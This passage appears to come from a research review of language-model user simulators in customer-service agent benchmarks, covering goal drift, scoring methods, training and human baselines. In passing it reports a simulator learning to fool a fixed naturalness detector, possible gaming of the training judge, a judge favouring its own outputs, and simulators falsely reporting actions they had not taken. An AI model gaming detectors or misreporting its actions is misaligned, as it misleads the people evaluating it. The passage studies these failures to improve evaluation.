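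They also fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next, apparently on data from a companion writing task:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

A negative b means that divergence tends to fall after it has been high, and so settles around −a/b. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. But for Llama-3.1-70B, b was about −1.05, and at exactly −1 the next turn's divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Random scatter around a fixed average would produce the same fit. The results are therefore evidence against steady fading, but they don't show that anything pulls a simulator back towards its goal. Distance from GPT-4.1 is also an indirect measure of drift, because a simulator could stay equally far from GPT-4.1 throughout and still drop its price limit in the ninth turn.

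A second explanation is that the simulator has too much to keep track of. The closest test is in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026), which uses 500 travel-booking goals of about 930 words each. A goal might require the customer to try five car models in order, take a taxi if every train is full, and book a restaurant for a time that depends on when they arrive. The simulator succeeds only if it makes every request in the right order with the right details. Success fell as the number of required steps rose from 11 to 38. But more steps also make the conversation longer, so fading predicts the same decline.

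Two further results favour the second explanation. Qwen3-235B completed 62.8% of the workflows when the assistant reported only which booking had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant also restated what it had just tried. The goals were the same, but the second assistant left a better record of progress. When Teja and colleagues repeated the entire goal at every turn, success fell from 72.6% to 64.2%. Fading is hard to reconcile with this drop, since repetition should help a model that is forgetting its instructions. More likely, the simulator lost track of what it had already done. This dependence on the assistant's wording might also help explain why, in the J-tau audit, the same simulated customer caused more failures with some agents than with others.

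The third explanation is that simulators are too agreeable. Developers train most chat models to be helpful assistants, but a customer sometimes has to be stubborn. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban et al., 2025) tested this with 2,000 trivia questions. The simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested something else. For instance, when the user asked who sang "I'm a Nut", the assistant offered to explore unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o stuck to its question 71% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%, while three models trained on real users' messages did so 94% to 98% of the time.

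The cleanest comparison is between two models built on the same base, Llama3-8B. The assistant version stuck to its question 78% of the time, while the version that Naous and colleagues trained to write users' messages did so 95% of the time, so the later training matters. The researchers suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to please whoever they are talking to, but they didn't measure it separately or vary it.

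The internal activity of one model gives some evidence that simulators slide back into the assistant's role. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in Qwen 3.5 9B's activity that separates the user's point of view from the assistant's. The user signal weakened as conversations went on. Strengthening it artificially made messages shorter and more casual, and made the model more likely to give up on an assistant that had failed. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether strengthening the signal also helped the model keep a goal.

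### Splitting the goal into parts

In UGST, GPT-4o first sorts the contents of the goal into five categories. The profile describes the customer, who might live in New York and be a bit angry. Policies are rules for the whole conversation, such as revealing little about oneself or always taking the cheapest option. Objectives are the tasks, such as booking a flight. Each objective can have requirements, such as one checked bag, and preferences, such as an aisle seat.

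After every turn, a second model, Qwen-2.5-72B, updates the status of each part under these rules:

| Part of the goal | Starts as | Can change to | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, policy | ALIGNED | MISALIGNED at the first breach, permanently | ALIGNED |
| Preference | MISALIGNED | ALIGNED once the customer expresses it | ALIGNED |
| Objective, requirement | INCOMPLETE | ATTEMPTED, then COMPLETE | ATTEMPTED or COMPLETE |

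ATTEMPTED means the simulator tried hard enough but couldn't proceed for reasons outside its control, such as a mistake by the agent. Without this status, the simulator would lose marks for the agent's failures. The score for each category is the percentage of its parts that end in success, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the five percentages.

The same drift can pass or fail depending on how GPT-4o classifies the parts of a goal before the conversation starts. For example, Ivan Hernandez wants to cancel his order only if the refund can go to a gift card. Suppose his simulator asks for a gift card refund, is told it's impossible and cancels anyway. If GPT-4o has classified the condition as a preference, it becomes ALIGNED as soon as the simulator mentions the gift card, and the published rules don't describe any way for it to lose that status. If GPT-4o has classified it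 as a requirement, the judge could reasonably mark it ATTEMPTED, which also counts as success. It would clearly become MISALIGNED only if GPT-4o had classified it as a policy.

Mehri and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against 30 goals they had split by hand. GPT-4o found nearly all the parts and put 92% of them in the right category.

### Policies go first

Besides τ-bench, Mehri and colleagues used 150 new goals, which they call MultiWOZ Challenge. The original MultiWOZ goals were too easy, since even Llama-3.1-8B scored over 95% on them. The new ones combine several objectives with a profile and a policy, and some include requests that are impossible or that change if a condition is met. GPT-4o mini played the agent throughout. These are the scores of simulators that received only their usual prompt:

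| Simulator and domain | Profile | Policies | Objectives | Requirements | Preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 97.4% | 65.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, retail | 91.7% | 46.1% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MultiWOZ Challenge | 72.0% | 31.0% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 93.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 90.9% | 41.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 81.8% |

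Llama-3.3-70B had the best average of the five models in every domain, yet it broke about a third of its airline policies and more than half of its retail ones, even though it pursued almost every objective. Larger models didn't reliably follow policies better. On MultiWOZ Challenge, Gemma-3-27B followed 50% of its policies, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B each followed 31%.

Part of the gap between policies and objectives comes from the scoring rules. A simulator needs only one good attempt to get credit for an objective, but a single lapse permanently fails it on a policy. If it follows a policy in 96% of turns, with lapses at random, it has about a 66% chance of completing ten turns without a breach, which is almost exactly Llama-3.3-70B's airline score. A single lapse also fails a profile, yet profiles score much higher, but the judge is instructed that most turns won't call for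 showing the profile and that it should lean towards ALIGNED.

Some policy violations also matter more than others. The error is usually benign when a simulated customer who is supposed to be private reveals too much, but when one who should always take the cheapest option accepts a more expensive flight, the wrong booking ends up in the database. UGST puts both errors in the same category, so its scores can't be converted into a rate of critical errors.

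The simulators all date from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) or early 2025 (Gemma 3), so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to the newer models that now play the customer in many benchmarks. Recent models still drift, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 of them on long coding sessions and found that drift from the assistant persona wasn't confined to one developer or model family, although its size varied between models and keeping that persona is a rather different task from playing a customer.

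### Reminding the simulator at every turn

The simplest use of UGST is to show the simulator its latest goal state before each message, including which parts are complete and which remain. Mehri and colleagues call this inference-time steering. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's airline average from 81.8% to 87.2%. On MultiWOZ Challenge, it raised the share of policies that Llama-3.3-70B followed from 31.0% to 64.3%.

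Steering also made some simulators worse. Gemma-3-27B's average on MultiWOZ Challenge fell from 83.0% to 73.9%, with losses in all five categories. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 88.3% of its airline profile details without steering and 77.9% with it. Mehri and colleagues report these drops without explaining them.

To test whether tracking progress mattered, they also tried repeating the original goal at each turn with no record of progress. The results are weak evidence that it did. The full goal state scored higher in 10 of the 15 comparisons (five models on three datasets), and they conclude that it generally works better, but its losses were larger than its wins. Averaged over all 15, repeating the goal alone scores 0.1 points higher, and either kind of reminder beats no reminder by little more than one point.

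Teja and colleagues make a better case for state tracking, although their results also show that it can easily go wrong. Their simulators keep their own records. One version kept a structured list of the options it had tried and those that remained, but didn't record whether the last attempt had succeeded. In half of the runs, it booked a taxi and then asked for the other cars on the list. Its success rate was 35.0%, less than half that of the simulator with no list. The version they recommend, ReUST, writes down the current task, the result of each attempt and the next step before every message. With ReUST, Qwen3-235B reached 93.2%.

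The smallest model tested, Qwen3-32B, did worse with ReUST, falling from 25.2% to 16.8%. The workflows also suit this kind of bookkeeping because they are largely lists of options to try in order. The same notes might not stop Ivan's simulator from treating a firm condition as a mild preference.

Reminders at fixed points have worked more consistently. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt improved compliance, especially in later rounds. In τ-bench, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, which raised a judging model's ratings of the simulators by 16% to 27% and cut the simulators' divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. In their fitted model, the level at which divergence settles rose slightly with reminders for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7, although they describe a consistent fall in their summary.

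The most recent comparison suggests that correcting the specific behaviours that have drifted works better than repeating the persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD. A generic reminder to stay in character reduced drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full persona reduced it by 35% to 38%. Targeted corrections written by a monitoring model reduced it by 87%, though no method eliminated it.

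The 87% probably overstates the monitor's performance, because the monitor was given the student's ratings on the same 18 questions that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift. They also studied a personality, which a model can express in almost any sentence, whereas a condition in a customer's goal may matter only once, when the agent makes the wrong offer.

### Training simulators to keep their goals

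Computing a goal state after every turn takes a lot of computation, so Mehri and colleagues trained two small models to work without it. They first used Llama-3.3-70B with steering to generate 1,000 conversations in which it wrote its reasoning about the goal before each message. Half of the goals came from τ-bench's retail training tasks and half were new MultiWOZ goals. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to imitate both the reasoning and the messages.

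The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several replies to the same conversation (here, eight) and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. UGST supplies the score of each reply u:

$$R(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} 0.5 \, I_j(u)$$

Each I stands for one of five conditions and is 1 if the reply meets that condition and 0 otherwise. The reply should fit the profile, follow the policies, pursue or complete an objective, pursue or complete that objective's requirements, and respect the preferences. A reply that meets all five scores 2.5. Breaking a policy lowers the score by 0.5, the same as ignoring a preference.

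| Average score | Airline | Retail | MultiWOZ Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 81.8% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 87.2% | 85.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 87.4% | 83.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt only | 82.7% | 82.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, steered | 84.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
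| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 89.7% | 79.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 83.2% | 75.4% |

The airline results are the most impressive, because the training data contained no airline tasks. After training, both small models scored slightly higher than the untrained Llama-3.3-70B. About four-fifths of Llama-3.1-8B's gain came from policies, which rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, and preferences, which rose from 81.0% to 97.6%. However, the sample is small. The published percentages fit a total of 61 airline policies, so the model kept about 13 more policies than before.

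Results on retail tasks improved much less, even though these tasks made up half of the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, steering alone did as well as the full training. On MultiWOZ Challenge, the trained Llama-3.1-8B pursued 99.7% of its objectives, but its profile score fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. This may be because the parts of the goal are weighted equally, so a reply that gives up the profile to advance an objective loses nothing overall.

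The reward also has no term for sounding like a person or for ending the conversation at the right time. A judging model's rating of Llama-3.1-8B's naturalness slipped from 4.05 to 3.85 out of 5. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, include both in the reward for their simulator, UserLM-2.0:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

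Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself word for word, copies its instructions or starts acting as the assistant, and a quality of 0 cancels the other terms. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the user's messages convey. The termination term is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every detail and −0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon.

To assess naturalness, Gul and colleagues trained a detector to tell the simulator's messages from those of real users, and retrained it every 25 steps. When they left the detector fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

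UserLM-2.0 produced conversations that met all the standards for 46% of goals, against 14% for the best earlier purpose-built simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol, with only a prompt, followed its goals well but passed the naturalness test in 10% of conversations, compared with 72% for UserLM-2.0. However, the goals were ordinary chatbot requests, and coverage only checks that the user mentions each detail, so a customer who states a condition and later gives it up would still get a full coverage score.

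### Testing the measure

Ten graduate-level annotators tracked goal states by hand in 30 conversations, and the judging model's statuses matched theirs 85.7% of the time. Agreement was 91.7% on profiles but only 72.7% on policies, the category with the most drift. A MISALIGNED mark is permanent, so false alarms accumulate over a conversation. A judge that wrongly reported a breach in 3% of turns would mark about a quarter of perfectly kept policies as broken after ten turns. The simulators may therefore be better at keeping policies than their scores suggest, but they could also be worse, since the agreement figure doesn't show which way the judge tends to err.

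The near-perfect scores on objectives should also be interpreted carefully. Because ATTEMPTED counts as success, a score of 98.1% means the customer raised nearly every request and pursued it far enough to satisfy the judge. Mehri and colleagues don't report how many of these requests the agent completed.

UGST is also both the reward and the test, so some of the improvement after training may come from learning to score well with the judge. The only separate check on goal-keeping compares the wording of the customer's messages with that of the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, this similarity rose only from 0.819 to 0.836, and a simulator could raise it just by staying closer to the goal's wording.

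The biggest gap is that Mehri and colleagues don't report agents' pass rates. A simulator could raise its average by expressing more preferences and still drop the one condition that decides the final database state. Comparing agents' scores before and after the simulator's training would help, but the results could be hard to interpret. When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with their own trained user model, the assistant's success on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the drop to more realistic users. But their model also conveyed only about 76% of the goal, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added its own demands, so the simulator may have caused some of the assistant's extra failures.

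## UserProxyBench: one agent tested against seven simulated users

Measuring how a simulator's lapses affect an agent's score requires keeping the agent fixed and changing only the simulator. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the fixed agent and had seven models take turns playing the customer. GPT-5.5's mean reward (the share of tasks it passed, averaged over four domains) was 0.796 with the most favourable simulator and 0.644 with the least favourable.

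### Scoring the customer against its script

The 375 tasks come from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. Each simulator played each task once, for a total of 2,625 conversations. The usual end-state check evaluated the agent, and a new measure, the User Fidelity Score (UFS), evaluated the simulated user.

To build the UFS, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, 2,141 in total. Its inputs were the hidden task specification, the general rules for simulators, the list of the customer's tools and one sample conversation. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it was based on and concern only the customer, so that the agent's mistakes wouldn't count against the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations one criterion at a time, without being told which model had played the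 customer.

A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator passes every criterion that applies:

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is 1 if the simulator passes criterion j in conversation i and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the product for that conversation 0. The UFS is the share of the N conversations in which the simulator passes every criterion.

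Ivan Hernandez and his air purifier can serve as an example again, with five invented criteria. He should wait until the agent asks for his postcode, not make up an email address, ask about removing the purifier, refuse to cancel unless the refund goes to a gift card, and stay until the agent has dealt with his request. If his simulator meets all five criteria in two conversations but accepts a credit card refund in a third, it passes 14 of 15 checks, and its UFS is 2/3, or about 0.67. The UFS would be the same if the third Ivan had insisted on the gift card and merely given his postcode too early.

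This all-or-nothing rule makes small lapse rates look large. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that passed each one independently with 95% probability would have a UFS of only about 0.75.

The criteria cover four types of failure. Goal deviation, the closest to goal drift, includes abandoning the goal, accepting a forbidden or insufficient outcome, and stopping too early. The other three are premature disclosure, ungrounded claims (such as an invented phone reading), and missed information, where the customer withholds an answer or skips an action the agent asked for.

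### How far the agent's score moved

All the rewards below belong to the same agent:

| Simulated customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Mean reward | Mean UFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.458 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.895 | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.443 | 0.779 | 0.612 |
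| Gemma-31B | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.433 | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.833 | 0.880 | 0.728 | 0.438 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.947 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.412 | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.895 | 0.640 | 0.588 | 0.454 | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The gap between the best and worst result was 0.298 in retail, 0.280 in airline and 0.132 in telecom. The gap was only 0.046 in banking, where GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the tasks with every simulated user.

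GPT-5.4-mini accounts for much of this spread. Without it, the range in mean reward halves, from 0.152 to 0.076, and the airline gap shrinks from 0.280 to 0.120. With only 50 airline tasks and one run of each, six equally good simulators could differ by about 0.12 by chance. The remaining retail gap of 0.167 is harder to attribute to chance.

Earlier results were similar. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with different simulated users on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, running each combination three times. The agent passed 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The standard deviations were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

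Neither experiment shows whether a change of simulator affects all agents equally. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on a language model by a team under Tuo Zhao, covers four agents and three simulators, with four runs per task. These are the retail pass rates, including those of an early version of the team's own model:

| Simulated customer | Rufus-Air | Nemotron-3-Super | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
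|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 68.2% | 68.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

Changing the simulator from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 23.7 points but INTELLECT-3's by only 7.3, and INTELLECT-3 fell from second place to last. So adding the same number of points to every agent's score can't correct for the choice of simulator. In telecom, the four agents ranked in the same order under all three simulators, though every agent did worse with Sonnet 4.5 than with the older Sonnet 4.

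This complicates comparisons of published τ²-bench scores. *Rufus-Air* used Sonnet 5 to simulate the customer, while Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3-235B. Two of the technical reports that *Rufus-Air* drew on for comparison scores don't state which model simulated the customer.

### Lost goals and early answers

Jain and Sandhu counted 134 goal deviations, which affect about 5% of conversations at most, and 480 premature disclosures. They compared GPT-5.5's pass rate in conversations with and without each kind of failure. They did this separately for each pairing of a simulator with a domain, leaving out pairings with fewer than five conversations in either group, and averaged the differences.

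On average, the pass rate was 0.515 lower when the customer deviated from the goal, but only 0.043 lower when the customer disclosed something too early. For early disclosure, the median difference was positive, at 0.033, and the direction of the difference varied between pairings.

The end-state check explains most of this contrast. If Ivan gives up his gift card condition, the database ends up wrong. In one telecom conversation, the customer opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent hasn't asked for either detail, so the simulator has broken its instructions, but the same repair will still fix the phone.

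Early answers also reduce the agent's work. In successful runs, GPT-5.5 made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the customer disclosed too much. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked most of those questions anyway, but a weaker agent might forget to ask and still pass because the customer volunteered the answer.

Simulator errors can therefore raise an agent's score as well as lower it. On some benchmarks, the net effect may well be to raise it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent had a higher success rate with most general-purpose simulators than with people playing the same customers.

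The 0.515 is an association, and the true effect of goal drift is probably smaller, because hard tasks probably cause both drift and failure. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent passes 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and the simulator drifts in 1% of easy conversations and 9% of hard ones. Even if drift did no harm, the pass rate would be about 46% with drift and 69% without it. This large difference in difficulty would therefore produce a gap of 0.23, a little under half of the 0.515.

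The agent's failure may also come first. Accepting an insufficient outcome counts as goal deviation, and a customer is most likely to face that choice after the agent has already made a mistake. The simulator should still have objected, but the run might have failed even if it had.

The average also comes from an uneven sample. With 28 pairings of simulator and domain, 134 deviations amount to fewer than five per pairing, so many pairings must have dropped out of the comparison. The remaining pairings are those where simulators deviated most often.

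A better test would use the same data but compare only conversations about the same task. Each task has seven conversations with the same agent, and the customer may have kept the goal in some but not others. This comparison would remove the differences in task difficulty, but it wouldn't show which mistake came first. Jain and Sandhu don't report it.

Even at face value, the 0.515 implies that goal deviation would have lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate by less than 3 points on average across the seven simulators. In the 2025 audit of τ²-bench, critical errors could account for much more, 12 or 13 points in airline and retail, although the audit counted other kinds of error too. It is unclear how much of GPT-5.4-mini's poor performance comes from drift, because Jain and Sandhu don't break down goal deviation by simulator.

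### Why reward can't screen simulators

Keeping only the conversations in which the agent passed doesn't work well as a way to remove bad ones, because a pass is weak evidence that the simulator behaved correctly. The simulator broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of successful conversations and in about 33% of failed ones, a figure inferred from the results for each domain.

Roughly two-thirds of the conversations counted in the 24.4% come from telecom, where about 43% of successful runs contained a violation, compared with about 13% in the other three domains together. GPT-5.5 passed roughly 89% of the telecom runs in which the customer broke an instruction and 93% of the others.

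Telecom was also the domain where the 2025 audit had found the fewest simulator errors. The audit had no category for premature disclosure, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Some of the violations in successful runs are more serious than giving a phone number too early. In one telecom conversation, Gemma-26B, as the customer, told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode and had waited a bit. It had not called the tool that turns airplane mode off, so the phone was still in that mode. The agent, GPT-5.5, still passed the task. Jain and Sandhu don't explain how, but the simulator may have made the change later in the conversation.

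In another conversation, the same simulator is trying to send a picture message. The most recent check on the phone returned a failure, but the simulator reports that the message was sent and describes the progress bar reaching the end. An agent that accepts this report has no reason to keep looking for the fault. If the fault is still there at the end, the final check will record it as the agent's failure.

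Average reward is no better as a guide to which simulator to use. GPT-5.5 earned the same telecom reward, 0.947, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as simulated users, but their UFS in that domain was 0.474 and 0.737, respectively. In airline, GPT-5.5 scored highest with Qwen3.6-35B, which broke its instructions in 32% of conversations.

Jain and Sandhu propose choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches a required UFS. For a required UFS of 0.84, that is Gemma-31B, which costs about 1.75 cents per conversation. Gemini-3.5-Flash costs about three times as much and scores 0.019 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 375 conversations per simulator.

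The overall UFS is a poor basis for that choice if goal drift is the main concern, because premature disclosure dominates the score. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third, and Gemma-26B falls from fourth to last. Across the seven models, the disclosure score and the score on the remaining criteria are almost uncorrelated (0.071), so a simulator that discloses too early may still keep to its goal.

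### Can a language model judge the customer?

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so if it misread a script when writing a criterion, it could easily repeat the mistake when grading. It also shares a developer with one of the seven simulators, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) show that a judge can favor its own output even when criteria are clear. They tested twelve models as judges of requirements that a program could verify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failed code tests 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models, though it showed no such bias on simple writing instructions.

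Hiding the simulator's identity from the judge only partly guards against favouritism, since a model may recognise a familiar style. Sonnet 4.6 came third on UFS, so any favouritism didn't put it first, but it could have moved the model up a place or two.

The human check on the grading was limited. One of the two researchers read ten tasks from start to finish and reviewed another 50 criteria and judgements, which led to two changes in the method. Jain and Sandhu call a blinded study with several human raters the most important next step.

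UserProxyBench also includes a check that needs no judge. In telecom, the answer key lists the changes the customer must make to the phone, and a program can compare these with the simulator's tool calls. Of 658 conversations, 54 lacked a required change. In 23 of the 54, the simulator still passed every criterion, and in 20 it passed a criterion directly related to the missing action.

Some of these may not be grading errors. If the agent never asked the customer to change a setting, the simulator was right to leave it alone. The cases where a directly relevant criterion passed are more worrying. Gemma-26B said it had switched airplane mode when it hadn't, and a judge could grade such a case wrongly by believing the customer's account. Including the tool check would change each simulator's telecom UFS by 0.009 to 0.070, without changing the simulators' order.

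The UFS barely measures self-contradiction. Jain and Sandhu list it among their 19 types of failure, but none of the 2,141 criteria tests for it, probably because every criterion has to quote an instruction rather than an earlier message. The Ivan who refuses to cancel and then asks for a cancellation would still fail, because his script forbids it, but a customer who contradicts herself about something her script leaves open would pass.

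Reported rates of simulator error also vary widely between audits with different judges. Claude Opus 4.8 found a violation in about 27% of all conversations. In the J-tau audit, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, Yano and colleagues report at least one customer error in 54% to 63% of conversations with their best simulator. The audits also differed in language, simulators and instructions to the judge, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the simulators' actual behaviour.

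One way to test such measures is to plant errors and see which ones they catch. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered simulated users who were asking agents to build things such as web apps and games. The ten alterations included changing the users' goal, removing their constraints and telling them to approve broken work. Of four existing sets of measures, two caught six alterations each, one caught five and one caught none. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but were designed after the researchers had seen where the others fell short. The researchers didn't test the UFS.

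Groups of users who approved broken work almost always scored higher on VISTA, one of the four sets, than groups who didn't. This may be because a user who never objects has few chances to be inconsistent. Such a user is close to the worst case for a benchmark, since an agent can satisfy it without doing the job.

A measure "catches" an alteration here if it gives the altered conversations lower scores on average, which is much easier than spotting an individual bad conversation. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues changed the user's goal, their best single measure scored the unaltered conversation higher in only 67% of pairs, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%. They also tested their measures as filters against five kinds of alteration. With the threshold set to let through 5% of altered conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the unaltered ones.

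The right verdict isn't always obvious, either. In one example, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history as the topic. The simulated user started from the same request but chose "Digital Mysteries" and asked for a matching name, logo and banner. Two of the existing measures gave the simulator a perfect score for keeping the goal, while the new one recorded major drift. But the opening request didn't specify a topic, and the real user seems to have picked alternate history from the agent's suggestions. A person who heard different suggestions might also have picked something else.

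## Human users on the same tasks: how much user error is normal

The audits described so far measure simulated customers against their scripts, so the ideal error rate is zero. People who play the same customers from the same instructions also make mistakes, such as giving wrong reservation numbers, dropping conditions and approving the wrong item. How often people spoil a task is therefore a useful baseline for judging whether a simulator does so too often.

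Three studies from 2026 make this comparison, two of them with the same human conversations.

### People in the customer's role

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, an online panel for research participants. These participants played the customers in all 165 original τ-bench airline and retail tasks, three times per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They saw the task instructions and role-playing rules beside the chat window and typed a stop command when they thought they were done. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

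GPT-5.2 had a 63.6% pass rate with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those simulators following instructions poorly.

They also compared how people and simulators behave, using four groups of measures: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Programs count features such as polite words, and each simulator's average M is compared with the human average H:

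$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48 out of 100. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, which gives a score of about 7.

None of these measures shows whether the customer kept to the goal. The closest one counts phrases that signal a change of plan, such as "instead". GPT-4o used these phrases in 19.1% of messages and people used them in 8.4%, but Ivan Hernandez would use them even while following his script perfectly.

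A separate measure, expected calibration error (ECE), compares the agent's results. It sorts tasks into difficulty levels b and averages the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, where w is each level's share of the tasks:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \left| s_b^{\text{sim}} - s_b^{\text{human}} \right|$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people by 0.081 on this measure, the same amount by which different batches of participants differed from one another. But a simulator can evidently give an agent roughly the right score without talking like a person, since Claude scored only 60.3 out of 100 on the study's overall index of human likeness, compared with 92.7 for people and 76.0 for the best simulator.

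Error rates based on the human conversations are probably too low. GPT-5 rated how well each participant had followed the instructions, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that it passed. In a test of this filter on 51 conversations, a researcher rejected 11. The filter is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removes some of the errors that a baseline should count.

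### Who caused the failures

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used 483 of these conversations to measure how often the customer was to blame for a failure. They left out the rest because τ²-bench no longer includes those tasks. Their method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), turns a recorded conversation into short instructions about the customer's manner, such as replying in fragments, and adds them to the simulator's usual prompt. They tested it against plain simulators and several other methods, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and gave the simulators the same task descriptions that the people had received.

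GPT-5.6 Terra read each conversation that failed the end-state check, along with the task instructions and success criteria, and named the primary cause of failure. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels, refined the categories after each batch, and changed only one label in the last. Because the researcher checked the model's labels instead of labeling independently, this low correction rate is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate readers. The final list has twelve kinds of agent failure, three kinds of user failure and one environment category for faults in the test setup, such as a limit on conversation length.

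With n for the number of successes (S) and of failures caused by the user (U), agent (A) and environment (E), the two main figures are:

$$\text{user share} = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_A + n_E} \qquad \text{adjusted success} = \frac{n_S}{n_S + n_A}$$

With people, the success rate was 0.61, the user share 0.21 and the adjusted success 0.75. So the agent passed 61% of the conversations, users caused 21% of the failures, and the pass rate would be 75% after removing the failures that users or the environment caused. (The success rate differs slightly from the 63.6% in the earlier study because of the missing tasks and a different way of averaging the two domains.)

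A user share of 21% doesn't mean that people erred in 21% of conversations. Since 39% of conversations failed, people caused about 8% of all conversations to fail. The last column of the table makes the same rough calculation for each simulator:

| Customer | User share of failures | Success | Adjusted success | Conversations the user caused to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 61% | 75% | 8% |
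| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 29% | 70% | 81% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with CUE | 31% | 70% | 81% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with RealUserSim | 65% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, plain | 9% | 40% (probably about 70%) | 84% | 3% to 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with CUE | 16% | 73% | 85% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 35% | 40% | 53% | 21% |
| UserLM-8B | 75% | 22% | 70% | 59% |

RealUserSim adds a profile extracted from a real conversation, and UserLM-8B is the model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages.

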